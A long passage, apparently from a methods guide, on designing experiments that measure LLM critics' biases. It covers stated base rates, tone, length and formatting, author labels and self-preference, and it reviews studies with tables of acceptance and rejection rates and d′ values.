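The experimenter can tell the critic truthfully what percentage of the solutions are wrong, and still vary that percentage, by building three sets. The 50% set has 100 correct and 100 wrong solutions. Adding 300 more correct solutions gives a set in which 20% are wrong, and adding 300 more wrong ones instead gives a set in which 80% are wrong. The critic judges every solution in a separate conversation, and the experimenter scores only the 200 that all three sets share. The instructions should also say that accepting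 a wrong solution and rejecting a correct one are equally serious errors, or the critic may decide for itself how serious each one is.

If the critic is told that 50% of the test items are correct, a lean toward acceptance that was only a sensible default should disappear, while one due to agreeableness should remain. A preference for one answer word should also remain, which is a reason to include the reversed question.

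*Represented but misread* (2026) shows how such a test can go wrong. In that study, models classified items under a stated base rate, with "AI" as one of the two answers. Including a sentence about the base rate moved the threshold by 0.42 on average, and changing the order of the answer options moved it by 0.78. Sensitivity changed much less, by 0.13 and 0.16 respectively. Both threshold shifts are larger than the MATH-500 verifier's bias. A prompt that states a base rate is therefore a poor comparison for one that doesn't. The test should instead compare prompts that differ only in the number, with the answer options in both orders.

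The same paper found that in five of six model families, models gave the stated rate too little weight before post-training and too much afterwards, by an amount that varied with the model and the wording. A critic whose threshold doesn't change with the stated rate may therefore be agreeable, or it may just be bad at using base rates. A comparison of a critic before and after preference training has to include this test at both checkpoints, because a shift in leniency could come from a change in how the model uses the stated rate.

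## Varying tone and length while the error stays the same

A critic may accept a wrong solution partly because it reads well or sounds sure of itself. To test this, an experimenter changes how the solution is written and leaves the error alone. The wrong answer to the pen problem, where 12 × 8 becomes 94 and 74 pens remain, could take these six forms:

| Version | Text of the flawed solution |
|---|---|
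| Plain | 12 × 8 = 94. 94 − 20 = 74. There are 74 pens left. |
| Confident | 12 × 8 is certainly 94. 94 − 20 = 74. There are definitely 74 pens left. |
| Hedged | 12 × 8 is 94, I think. 94 − 20 = 74. There are probably 74 pens left. |
| Polished | Twelve boxes of eight pens hold 94 pens in all. Once the shop has sold 20 of them, 74 remain. |
| Padded | The pens come in boxes, so we start with the boxes. 12 × 8 = 94. That is the number of pens before the sale. 94 − 20 = 74. That is the number after it. There are 74 pens left. |
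| Claimed check | 12 × 8 = 94. 94 − 20 = 74. There are 74 pens left. I have checked every step. |

The correct solution takes the same six forms, with 96 and 76 in place of 94 and 74. The critic judges each text in a separate conversation.

The claimed check and the hedges change slightly more than the style. If authors who check their work are right more often, a critic has some reason to give weight to "I have checked every step". "Probably 74" is a weaker claim than "74", so the instructions should make clear that the critic is judging whether 74 is the right answer. Hedges also have to go in the same places in both solutions, because a hedge that appears only beside the error would show the critic where the error is.

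### Why the correct solution needs the same rewriting

Suppose a critic accepts 30% of wrong solutions and 80% of correct ones when both are plain, which gives d′ = 1.37. After polishing, it accepts 45% of the wrong ones. What this means depends on how it treats the polished correct solutions:

- If it accepts 89% of them, d′ is still about 1.37. Polish has made the critic more lenient, but no worse at telling wrong from right.
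- If it accepts 80% of them, d′ has fallen to 0.97, and the critic has also become more lenient.
- If it accepts 67% of them, d′ has fallen to 0.57 and the threshold has not moved at all.

Polishing only the wrong solutions raises false acceptance by the same 15 points whatever polish does to correct ones. Comparing polished wrong solutions with plain correct ones doesn't show how polish affects correct solutions either, since d′ is 0.97 regardless.

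### Keeping the facts fixed

Language models usually do the rewriting, and they may correct the error as they do. For numerical errors, the experimenter can prevent this by replacing the numbers with placeholders such as PRODUCT and ANSWER before the rewrite. A program then fills in the right or the wrong values, so the two solutions differ only in those values. This doesn't work for errors of logic, where the wording itself is wrong, so someone has to compare the texts to check that the error remains. The same model should also rewrite the plain version, with an instruction to keep the style plain. Otherwise, a difference in results between the plain and polished versions could come from the model's own way of writing.

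Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, printed the instructions they used to rewrite answers from an existing benchmark. To polish an answer, GPT-4o could change word choice, sentence structure, formality and flow, but could not add, remove or alter any claim, number or argument. To pad one, it could add redundant phrasing, examples that restated existing points, and elaborations of existing claims. For their own test set, they also regenerated any polished text that was more than 20% longer or shorter than the original, and any padded text outside 1.7 to 2.3 times the original length.

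A rewrite can stay within a length limit and still change the content. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 compare a published set of rewritten answers with their originals, and kept a rewrite only if both models found its substance unchanged. For most kinds of rewrite, 83% to 100% passed, but only 6% of those that added a quotation as supporting authority did. Without this check, an experimenter would have attributed the effect of new content to style. The checking models might overlook the same subtle changes as the critics, since both are language models, so a program should also confirm that each rewrite still contains the wrong value and does not contain the right one.

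Formatting needs to be controlled as carefully as wording. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), five critics compared answers in plain prose with the same content in markdown, with headings, bullets and bold type, so the right verdict was a tie. Four of the critics chose markdown more often than prose by 40 to 76 percentage points, and GPT-4o did so by 10. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose markdown only 57% of the time. A "polished" version that also adds bullet points would therefore mix the effects of wording and formatting, and the formatting effect could easily be the larger.

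### Separating length, tone and information

Confident text tends to be longer, so an experiment on confidence needs four versions of each solution: short and neutral, short and confident, long and neutral, and long and confident. Length is responsible if false acceptance rises by the same amount in both long versions, and tone is responsible if it rises only in the confident versions.

Neutral padding gives the critic more text to search, but it might also persuade the critic by making the solution look careful. Experimenters can remove the search by asking the critic to judge one named step, the same one in both the wrong and the correct solution. Any remaining effect of padding is then unlikely to come from a failure to find the flaw.

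Added information is the harder confound, because real solutions get longer by explaining more. The flawed pen solution could say that 10 × 8 = 80 and 2 × 8 = 14, so the total is 94. These steps make the solution longer, but they also give the critic a second, easier place to find the mistake. An experimenter studying length should therefore pad by repetition. Studying explanation requires adding real steps to both solutions and comparing them with versions padded to the same length by repetition.

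### Claims of having checked the work

Chen and colleagues varied how much checking an assistant claimed to have done. They used Yelp reviews to build 19 restaurant requests like the Nashville one, each with a correct and a wrong recommendation. Five critics accepted or rejected each recommendation, which came with no account of the work, a four-step summary, or a seven-step account that assessed each requirement in turn. The most elaborate version added a claim that the assistant had re-checked one requirement. For a wrong recommendation, this was the requirement the restaurant failed.

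The reviews appeared with or without the restaurant's name. Each critic judged every combination three times, which gave 4,560 judgments, 4,551 of them usable. The table pools the five critics and covers the reviews without restaurant names. The sign of c is the reverse of the paper's, so a positive c means a lean towards rejecting.

| Account of the work | Wrong accepted | Correct rejected | d′ | c |
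|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 39% | 2.42 | +0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 1% | 50% | 2.25 | +1.12 |
| Seven-step account | 0% | 60% | 2.66 | +1.59 |
| Seven steps plus a specific claim of checking | 0% | 60% | 2.68 | +1.58 |

More elaborate accounts made the critics reject more correct recommendations, but did not lead them to accept more wrong ones. Each step up the scale of elaborateness multiplied the odds of a wrongful rejection by 1.44 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 1.63), and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%.

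Chen and colleagues conclude that the threshold moved while sensitivity stayed roughly the same. The raw rates are solid, but that conclusion depends on very few verdicts. At each level, the critics judged about 285 wrong recommendations. They accepted four with no account of the work and none with a seven-step account. If they had accepted four in the second case as well, d′ would have been 1.90 instead of 2.66, which would look like a clear loss of sensitivity. When a critic accepts almost no wrong recommendations, a change in its rate of wrongful rejection shows that sensitivity or the threshold changed, but d′ and c can't reliably show which.

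The critics also differed widely, which the pooled figures don't show. Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no account and 96% with the most elaborate one. That rate rose from 53% to 75% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 37% to 58% for Gemma-3-27B, but only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% for two Claude Opus models. Qwen's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one, so it did not help identify the wrong rejections.

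A fuller account probably leads a critic to reject more often because it contains more claims that the critic can fail to confirm. When the reviews did not name their restaurants, about 60% of the wrongful rejections cited this problem, saying that the critic could not tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the names eliminated that complaint and cut wrongful rejections sharply, but the fuller account still raised the rate in the three critics it had affected most. Gemma's rate of wrongful rejection rose from 5% to 30%, MiniMax's from 26% to 54% and Qwen's from 25% to 65%. In about half of the remaining wrongful rejections, the critic objected that no review positively confirmed some requirement. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it told critics to verify claims against the evidence before deciding.

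Length, number of claims and claimed rigour all increased together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the effect. A long account that claimed no checking would have separated them, but the experiment didn't include one. The paper attributes the effect to claims of checking rather than length, because the longest account produced no more wrongful rejections than the seven-step one. But the longest account also made the strongest claim of checking, so this result counts equally against that explanation.

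The most important limit is that the critic was always given the evidence against a wrong recommendation. In the Nashville example, even the list of candidates gave the price tier of the restaurant that was too expensive. A false claim of checking does not make critics ignore a plain contradiction, but a critic might still rely on the author's assurance when the flaw is hard to find. Chen and colleagues suggest testing buried errors next.

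### When the critic has only its own knowledge

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave critics no such evidence. Ten critics judged answers to factual and mathematical questions, first from the answer alone and then with the generator's reasoning as well. The critics had to give a verdict without writing any reasoning of their own. On a factual question, a critic could only compare the answer with its existing knowledge.

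The paper reports errors as shares of all answers. Dividing them by the share of answers that were wrong or right gives the error rates used here. On 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, the generator Qwen3-8B was right 23.2% of the time. These are the results for four of the critics, with the answer alone before the arrow and with the reasoning added after it:

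| Critic | Wrong accepted | Correct rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 1.02 → 0.65 | −0.50 → −1.39 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% | 1.54 → 0.87 | +0.10 → −0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 1.49 → 1.40 | −0.62 → +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 1.88 → 1.59 | −0.37 → +0.64 |

The two weaker critics became much more lenient and the two stronger ones stricter. Tu and colleagues think the stronger critics used the reasoning with partial success, because accuracy rose from 63.4% to 76.2% for DeepSeek and from 75.8% to 84.0% for Claude. But more than three quarters of the answers were wrong, so a critic could gain accuracy just by becoming stricter, and one that rejected every answer would have scored 76.8%. All ten critics, including these two, had a lower d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from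 wrong ones, when they saw the reasoning, though with only 116 correct answers several of the differences are too small to trust individually.

Qwen3-8B became more lenient on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when it saw the reasoning. It accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12. Its accuracy still rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, because 94% of the answers were right and it accepted more of those too.

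These results cannot be attributed to presentation alone, because reasoning also contains information. In one example, the generator was asked when Toyota first came to the United States. It answered 1958, but its reasoning mentioned that some sources might give 1957, which was the reference answer. A critic that read this reasoning received a useful hint as well as fluent text.

The paper's other experiment comes closer to isolating style. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days, which broke the flow without changing the answer. They then made one or all of the statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The table shows the percentage of answers that critics accepted when the statements came at the beginning. In this set, 44.8% of the answers were correct.

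| Critic | Reasoning unchanged | Four true statements | One of the four false | All four false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0 | 61.0 | 58.8 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 18.4 | 13.4 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

For three of these critics, the interruption mattered more than whether the added statements were true. The interruption mattered less at the end of the reasoning, where Qwen3-8B still accepted 86.0% and GPT-4o accepted 39.2%. Making more of the statements false had no consistent effect.

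Tu and colleagues infer that natural fluency misleads critics into accepting answers. Their numbers support only the narrower claim that broken flow makes critics reject answers. Since 44.8% of the answers were right, DeepSeek must have rejected at least 97% of the correct ones after the four true statements, and GPT-4o at least 58%. The paper gives only the total share accepted, so we can't tell whether the critics also lost sensitivity. Four irrelevant statements in a row might also suggest that the generator had malfunctioned, which is a stronger signal than clumsy prose. A gentler test would keep every sentence relevant and make only the writing awkward.

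### Polished and padded answers in pairs

Li and colleagues asked seven critics to choose between a correct answer and one with a planted error. The error was an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an overstated claim or a missing condition. In the polished version, GPT-4o made the answers' tone more formal and authoritative. In the padded version, it doubled the length of the wrong answer and left the correct one unchanged.

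Most of the seven critics scored above 90% on most measures across the full set of 2,092 pairs, so the informative results come from 245 pairs on which at least one critic had failed. The table shows how often each critic chose correctly in both the plain and the rewritten version.

| Critic | Plain and polished | Plain and padded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.5% | 70.6% |
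| Llama-3.3-70B | 73.9% | 32.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.9% | 10.6% |

A low score here does not prove that the rewriting misled the critic, because the critic may have chosen wrongly in the plain version too. The columns imply that Llama chose correctly in at least 73.9% of the plain pairs. If both scores used the same plain verdicts, comparing them shows that padding reversed a correct choice in at least 41.7% of the pairs. The same calculation gives no evidence of any effect for Sonnet.

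Because only the wrong answer was padded, the result doesn't show whether Llama favoured the longer answer or missed the error in the extra text. Padding the correct answer instead would help distinguish these explanations, since a preference for length would then raise Llama's score. The two columns are also unequal tests, because polishing applies to both answers and favours neither, while padding gives only the wrong answer any advantage of length. A critic could therefore do well in the first column and still favour a polished answer over a plain one.

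A critic choosing between two answers has to pick one, so a general tendency to accept answers doesn't affect the result. Experiments with pairs can reveal a preference for one style, but not how often the critic would accept the wrong answer if it saw that answer alone.

### Two audits of length

Two audits from 2026 seem to disagree about whether critics favour longer answers. Soumik used 50 pairs, each with a short answer and an expanded version that was meant to add no new facts. The expanded versions were about 2.8 times as long on average, and a tie was again the right verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) instead used 2,391 unaltered pairs from MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions with human preferences. It calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the critic's verdict, which was below 0.011 for all 21 critics.

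Five critics appear in both audits, so the choice of models does not explain the disagreement.

| Critic | Chose longer minus chose shorter (Soumik) | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

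The audit gives little reason to think that any of the critics prefers shorter answers. Soumik describes Claude as doing so, but with 50 pairs, its figure of −0.12 means that it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, which could easily be chance. Critics do seem to differ, because the preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro for longer answers are too large to be easily explained by chance.

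The prompt also affected the scores. When Soumik asked for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, Claude's score rose to +0.06 and GPT-4o's to +0.26. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt and suppressed the models' built-in reasoning where they could. That might explain some of the difference between the two studies, but Llama and Gemini preferred longer answers even under Soumik's simplest prompt.

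The audits differ more in what they measured. In Soumik's pairs, the critic had little except length to choose by. In natural pairs, one answer is often better, and a critic that picks the better answer will show a correlation with length only if better answers tend to be longer or shorter. If shorter answers tend to be better, that could cancel out a real preference for longer ones. The preference could also affect only pairs of similar quality, which would weaken the correlation across all pairs.

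But dilution alone doesn't seem to explain the reported correlation. In another of Soumik's samples, people called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties. If Llama favoured the longer answer in those ties as strongly as in the expanded pairs, and length had no influence on the rest, the correlation would be around 0.1, about a hundred times the reported value. Natural pairs may differ less in length, which would lower the correlation, but hardly by a factor of a hundred.

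The reported correlations are surprisingly close to zero, since chance alone typically produces values of about 0.02 with 2,391 pairs. Norman and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, which may explain this. If they did not convert the verdicts from the swapped order back before calculating the correlation, any preference for length would cancel out. It is unclear from their definition whether they did, but the raw verdicts would be enough to check. Until someone does, Soumik's small experiment is better evidence about length than the larger audit, because it changed the length and held the content roughly constant.

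In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be longer was shorter than the original, so Soumik scored the verdicts by actual length. As a control, he added 25 pairs in which he cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length, so that the longer one really was better. All five critics chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. This shows that Claude and GPT-4o can recognise missing content without a general preference for length. It shows little about Llama and the two Gemini models, since a critic that always picked the longer answer would score 100%.

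### When presentation changes the verdict

Presentation matters least when the critic has something decisive to check against. Chen's critics had such a check for the wrong recommendations and hardly ever accepted one. Subramanian tested this more directly on late-2026 models, using RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct and wrong answers written in different styles. Jev 1.14, a model that returns probabilities for set questions without writing any text, was 12.9 points less accurate when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one than when the correct answer was. The gap shrank to 0.1 points when the model had a reference answer and only needed to judge whether each answer agreed with it.

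Without such a check, critics mostly seem to give elaborate writing a fixed amount of extra credit, whether the answer is right or wrong. On the full RM-Bench, another model of this kind, DReX-Max, was 93.3% accurate when the correct answer was more elaborate, 88.9% when the styles matched and 80.1% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. The first and last figures average 86.7%, only about 2 points below the accuracy with matched styles. This gap was almost the same for the other three models that Subramanian ran on the full set. Style therefore shifted verdicts towards the elaborate answer but reduced overall accuracy only slightly. Claude and GPT models, tested on a smaller sample, were also less accurate when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

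If a critic judges one solution at a time, extra credit of this kind would shift its threshold for accepting answers. Cai and colleagues found that pattern when plausible explanations made critics accept more wrong answers and more correct ones. The credit can also be negative, as it was for Chen's correct recommendations, and it can be large. When Subramanian tested rewrites that made the better of two answers sound angry, fearful or sad, critics kept their original verdict in only 9% to 42% of cases, and the audit of content barely changed those figures.

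A change in threshold can still reduce sensitivity outside the experiment. The critic in the earlier example has a d′ of 1.37 on plain solutions, and the same d′ on polished ones if polish only makes it more lenient. But its d′ falls to 0.97 if all the wrong solutions it reviews are polished and all the correct ones are plain. Whether polish does harm in practice therefore depends partly on which solutions tend to be polished.

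There is less evidence that presentation lowers sensitivity even when correct and wrong solutions are altered in the same way. The best evidence is that d′ dropped when Tu's critics saw the generator's reasoning, but that reasoning added content as well as style. Sensitivity should fall most when extra text hides a flaw that the critic could otherwise have found. Llama's results on padded answers are consistent with this but don't prove it. A decisive test would be to plant errors subtle enough that critics miss perhaps a third of them in plain text, then pad and polish both the wrong and the correct solutions.

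## Hiding or changing the stated author

Critics often rate their own work above that of other models, a tendency that researchers call self-preference. The term covers three possible causes. The prompt may name the critic as the author, the style may reveal the author, or the critic's own solutions may simply be better, in which case the higher rating is not bias.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but that much of this preference was for answers that really were better. Critics favoured their own wrong answers mainly on tasks they did badly on.

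Outside judges can show that a model's apparent preference for its own answers is not a bias. In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each compared its own answers with the other's. Qwen preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, slightly more than the 50.0% of the time that Llama preferred Qwen's. A panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so if anything Qwen underrated them. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with people on only 74 of 100 pairs in a separate check.

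### Crossing the true author with the stated one

To separate the label from the text, an experimenter collects wrong solutions by the critic and equally hard ones by another model. The critic judges each solution three times, in separate conversations: once with no author stated, once labelled as its own and once labelled as another model's. Suppose it accepts these shares of the wrong solutions:

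| True author | No author stated | Labelled as the critic's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic | 40% | 44% | 33% |
| Another model | 30% | 42% | 31% |

The label "your own" raises false acceptance by 11 points over the label "another model", whoever wrote the solution. Without a label, the critic's false acceptance rate is 10 points higher for its own solutions than for the other model's, but under either label the gap is 2 points. This suggests that the critic had been guessing the author from the style, and that the label replaced the guess. If the gap were 10 points in all three columns, the cause would more likely be in the solutions themselves. For example, their errors might be harder to find, or the critic might repeat them when checking.

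This reasoning depends on the critic treating the labels as true. If it doesn't, a label should have more effect on solutions that look like the stated author's work than on solutions that don't. The experimenter also needs to run the same six conditions with correct solutions, to see whether the label changes the critic's threshold for accepting solutions or its ability to tell correct ones from incorrect ones.

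Even a large label effect can be reasonable. Suppose the critic usually gets 20% of its own solutions wrong, the other model gets 40% wrong, and the critic has a d′ of 1.41. The critic then makes the fewest errors by accepting 61% of the wrong solutions labelled as its own and 34% of those labelled as the other model's. The experimenter can remove this justification by telling the critic that half of the solutions under each label are wrong, and building the test set to match.

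The wording of the label also affects scores. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the label "Claude" raised scores no matter which model had written the text, and the label "Gemini" lowered them, even when Gemini was the critic. Claude cut its scores for its own text by as much as 28 points when the text was labelled "Gemini". A Claude critic that prefers texts labelled "Claude" may therefore be responding to the name's reputation and not to the idea that it wrote them. Labels such as "you" and "another language model" avoid this problem.

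### Labels on work that has no style

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* used labels of this kind and removed style by showing critics no model-written text. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a shared list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times. The choices still differed enough between models that a simple classifier could identify which of the ten had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

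The same ten models then rated all 300 selections without labels, scoring each from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on each other, and whether the story would be worth telling. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others, and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 above, while Qwen3.6-35B rated its own 0.90 below. But most of the other critics also gave high scores to the selections by Kimi and GPT-5.5.

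A statistical model that allowed for each critic's severity and the quality of each model's selections still found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. This was due to two critics, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly the same score to everything, with at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. Such a critic will seem to favor its own selections if other critics rate them poorly. Without these two, the average self-preference was 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06).

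That result was less conclusive when the analysis kept all ten critics and let the effect vary between them. The average was again 0.18, but the interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44. The critics varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The blind condition therefore shows no clear sign of a shared self-preference, but individual critics may still favour or penalise their own selections.

The labels had a much clearer effect. For each critic, the experimenters formed 40 pairs of one selection by the critic and one by another model that it had rated almost equally in the blind condition. The critic then rated each selection alone, under both labels. The average scores were:

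| True author | Labelled as the critic's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The critic | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by 0.43 points, and the true author changed it by 0.02. Compared with their blind ratings, six of the ten critics raised scores under the label "your own" and lowered them under the other label. Of the remaining four, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for selections labeled as their own, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for selections labeled as others', and Llama lowered scores under both labels.

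The comparison with the blind ratings is less reliable than the comparison between labels. The labelled prompts also stated that someone had chosen the elements as the most useful for writing a story, which could change the scores by itself. A better blind prompt would include that statement and leave out only the author.

The experimenters repeated the test with 90 research proposals that the same ten models had written and another model had rewritten in one style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the label "your own" raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Simple favouritism would have raised all three scores, so the label may also change what the critic expects the work to be like.

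All of these results concern ratings of work that has no right answer. A shift of 0.43 on a 7-point scale is a poor guide to how many wrong solutions a critic would accept, because that depends on how many of them are close to its threshold for acceptance. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) measured endorsement of false statements, but its labels described other models whose answers were in the prompt, not the author of a solution under review. When all of those answers were wrong, labelling them as coming from authorities raised the average score for endorsing a falsehood from 0.255 to 0.397, on a scale from 0 to 1. The labels had little effect when some or all of the answers were right. A label may therefore matter most when nothing else in the prompt contradicts the error, but nobody seems to have run the crossed design on solutions that are definitely right or wrong.

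### Changing only the filename

Labels can also reach a critic by accident, for example through a filename. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to mark the writing in four of Popov's own documents on a scale of 0 to 10. The filename was either neutral or attributed the document to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or one of two people. Each critic marked every combination of document and filename 152 times.

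On average, the critics had no consistent preference for their own name over a rival's. The difference was −0.04 for GPT, −0.10 for Claude and +0.05 for Gemini. But Claude's average hides large effects in opposite directions:

| Document | Claude's mark under its own name minus its mark under a rival's |
|---|---|
| Answer to an exam question | +0.75 |
| Coursework for a teaching certificate | −0.09 |
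| Overview of junior chess in Wales | −0.49 |
| Part of a popular book | −0.56 |

Marking each version 152 times makes these four numbers precise, but four documents are still too few to be representative. With a different fourth document, Claude's average could easily have been positive. An experimenter with a fixed budget should use many more solutions and judge each one fewer times.

In a second experiment, Popov varied the author named in the filename, using 90 texts by models from the three critics' families and 12 marks for each version. To measure self-preference under the neutral filename, he estimated each critic's severity and each writer's quality from the marks that critics gave to other families' texts. He then compared these estimates with the marks that critics gave to their own family's texts. GPT's marks were 0.34 points higher than predicted and Gemini's were 0.55 higher,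 while Claude's were 0.28 lower. The filename had a smaller effect: GPT and Claude marked their own family's texts 0.02 points higher under their own name than under a rival's, and Gemini marked them 0.16 higher.

The story-element study found the opposite, a strong label effect and no clear effect of the true author. The two results are compatible because real prose has a style that a critic can recognise or just like, which the story elements lacked. A critic also has to infer that "Claude" in a filename refers to itself, whereas "your own selection" refers to it directly.

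How the document reaches the critic may also matter. In a small additional test with the filename included in the prompt, Claude gave the exam answer 3.56 under a neutral filename and 4.25 under its own name. When Claude opened the answer as an uploaded file in a different setup, its own name lowered the mark from 4.77 to 4.49. An experiment on how labels affect a working system should deliver them exactly as that system does.

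### Recognition and familiarity

Two explanations from 2024 still guide research on why a critic might prefer its own text when the text has no author label. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposed that critics recognise their own text. GPT-4 distinguished its own news summaries from those written by people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Across models with different amounts and kinds of training, those that recognised their own summaries better also preferred them more strongly.

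The correlation between recognition and preference held when the training was about something unrelated, such as a summary's length or its number of vowels. This makes it less likely that a side effect of the recognition training explains the correlation, but other features of the text could still drive both. In an early test with swapped labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to whichever summary had their own name on it, but only for one of the two sets of news articles. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set.

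*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) proposed familiarity, rather than recognition, as the cause of self-preference. It measured familiarity by perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a model. Most critics favoured text with low perplexity whether or not they had written it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so self-preference could arise without recognition.

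*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested familiarity and recognition as explanations for self-preference by comparing outputs with similar perplexity. It used a ratio that is above 1 when a critic favours its own outputs. Among the outputs with the lowest perplexity, which are the most predictable, the ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for health questions. Familiarity therefore doesn't fully explain self-preference. Self-preference was also stronger for outputs that the critic identified as its own. But a critic may guess that it wrote an output because it thinks the output is good, which weakens the evidence for recognition.

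The study of story elements offers its blind result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a model's own choices should be the most familiar to it. This is weak evidence, because the familiarity explanation is about how predictable a text is, and every selection came from the same 200 sentences.

Rewriting is a more direct way to remove differences in style. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style, Llama-3.1-8B's excess preference for its own answers, relative to the outside panel, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Style clearly contributes, but rewriting makes a text both less recognisable and less familiar, so the result doesn't show which of the two matters. To separate them, an experimenter would need texts that are equally predictable to the critic but that it identifies as its own to different degrees. The experimenter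 would also have to ask about authorship and quality in separate conversations.

### Comparing a critic's wrong answers with someone else's

A critic that chooses its own wrong answer may do so without favouring itself. If the question is too hard for the critic, it might choose anyone's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this on questions that the critic had answered wrongly or less well than another model. The critic first chose between its own answer and the better one. It then chose between that same better answer and an inferior one by a third model. Self-preference is the difference:

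excess = P(chooses its own wrong answer) − P(chooses another model's wrong answer).

These are some of the results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects, and on MATH-500:

| Critic and test | Chose its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points | 50 |
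| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 points | 145 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-500 | 28.3% | −2.1 points | 73 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the critic's uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference, leaving 10.4%. The 89.6% matches the plain average of the reductions in their results, excluding those for news summaries. That average counts a reduction as more than 100% where the excess was negative. Capping these reductions at 100% gives about 85%, so the main finding still holds. But several of the larger models, particularly Qwen2.5, still had an excess of 10 to 20 points.

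The comparison shows that most of these wrong choices don't depend on who wrote the answer. Roytburg and colleagues also measured how evenly the critics' probabilities were split between the two answers, and found similar values for the critic's own answers and for other models'. That suggests the critic is about as uncertain in both cases. Neither result shows that uncertainty causes the wrong choices. A critic might confidently choose another model's wrong answer because it would make the same mistake.

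Shared mistakes could also inflate the remaining excess if the critic would reach its own wrong answer again but not the other model's. When the experimenters compared only wrong answers that matched the critic's own, the results were similar but less precise. Any experiment on self-preference should include this check, and testing critics and generators from several model families can extend it.

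### Moving an error into the model's own turn

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) compared how models respond to the same errors in the user's message and in their own unfinished reply. In the simplest example, the user asks for 1 + 1, the text "The answer is 3" appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, and the model writes what comes next. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, it had the knowledge to correct it and didn't use it.

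Tsui defines the size of this blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message),

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model ends with the right answer. Across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table shows their average accuracy, and also what happened when the word "Wait" followed the error in the model's own reply:

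| Test | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Model's reply plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
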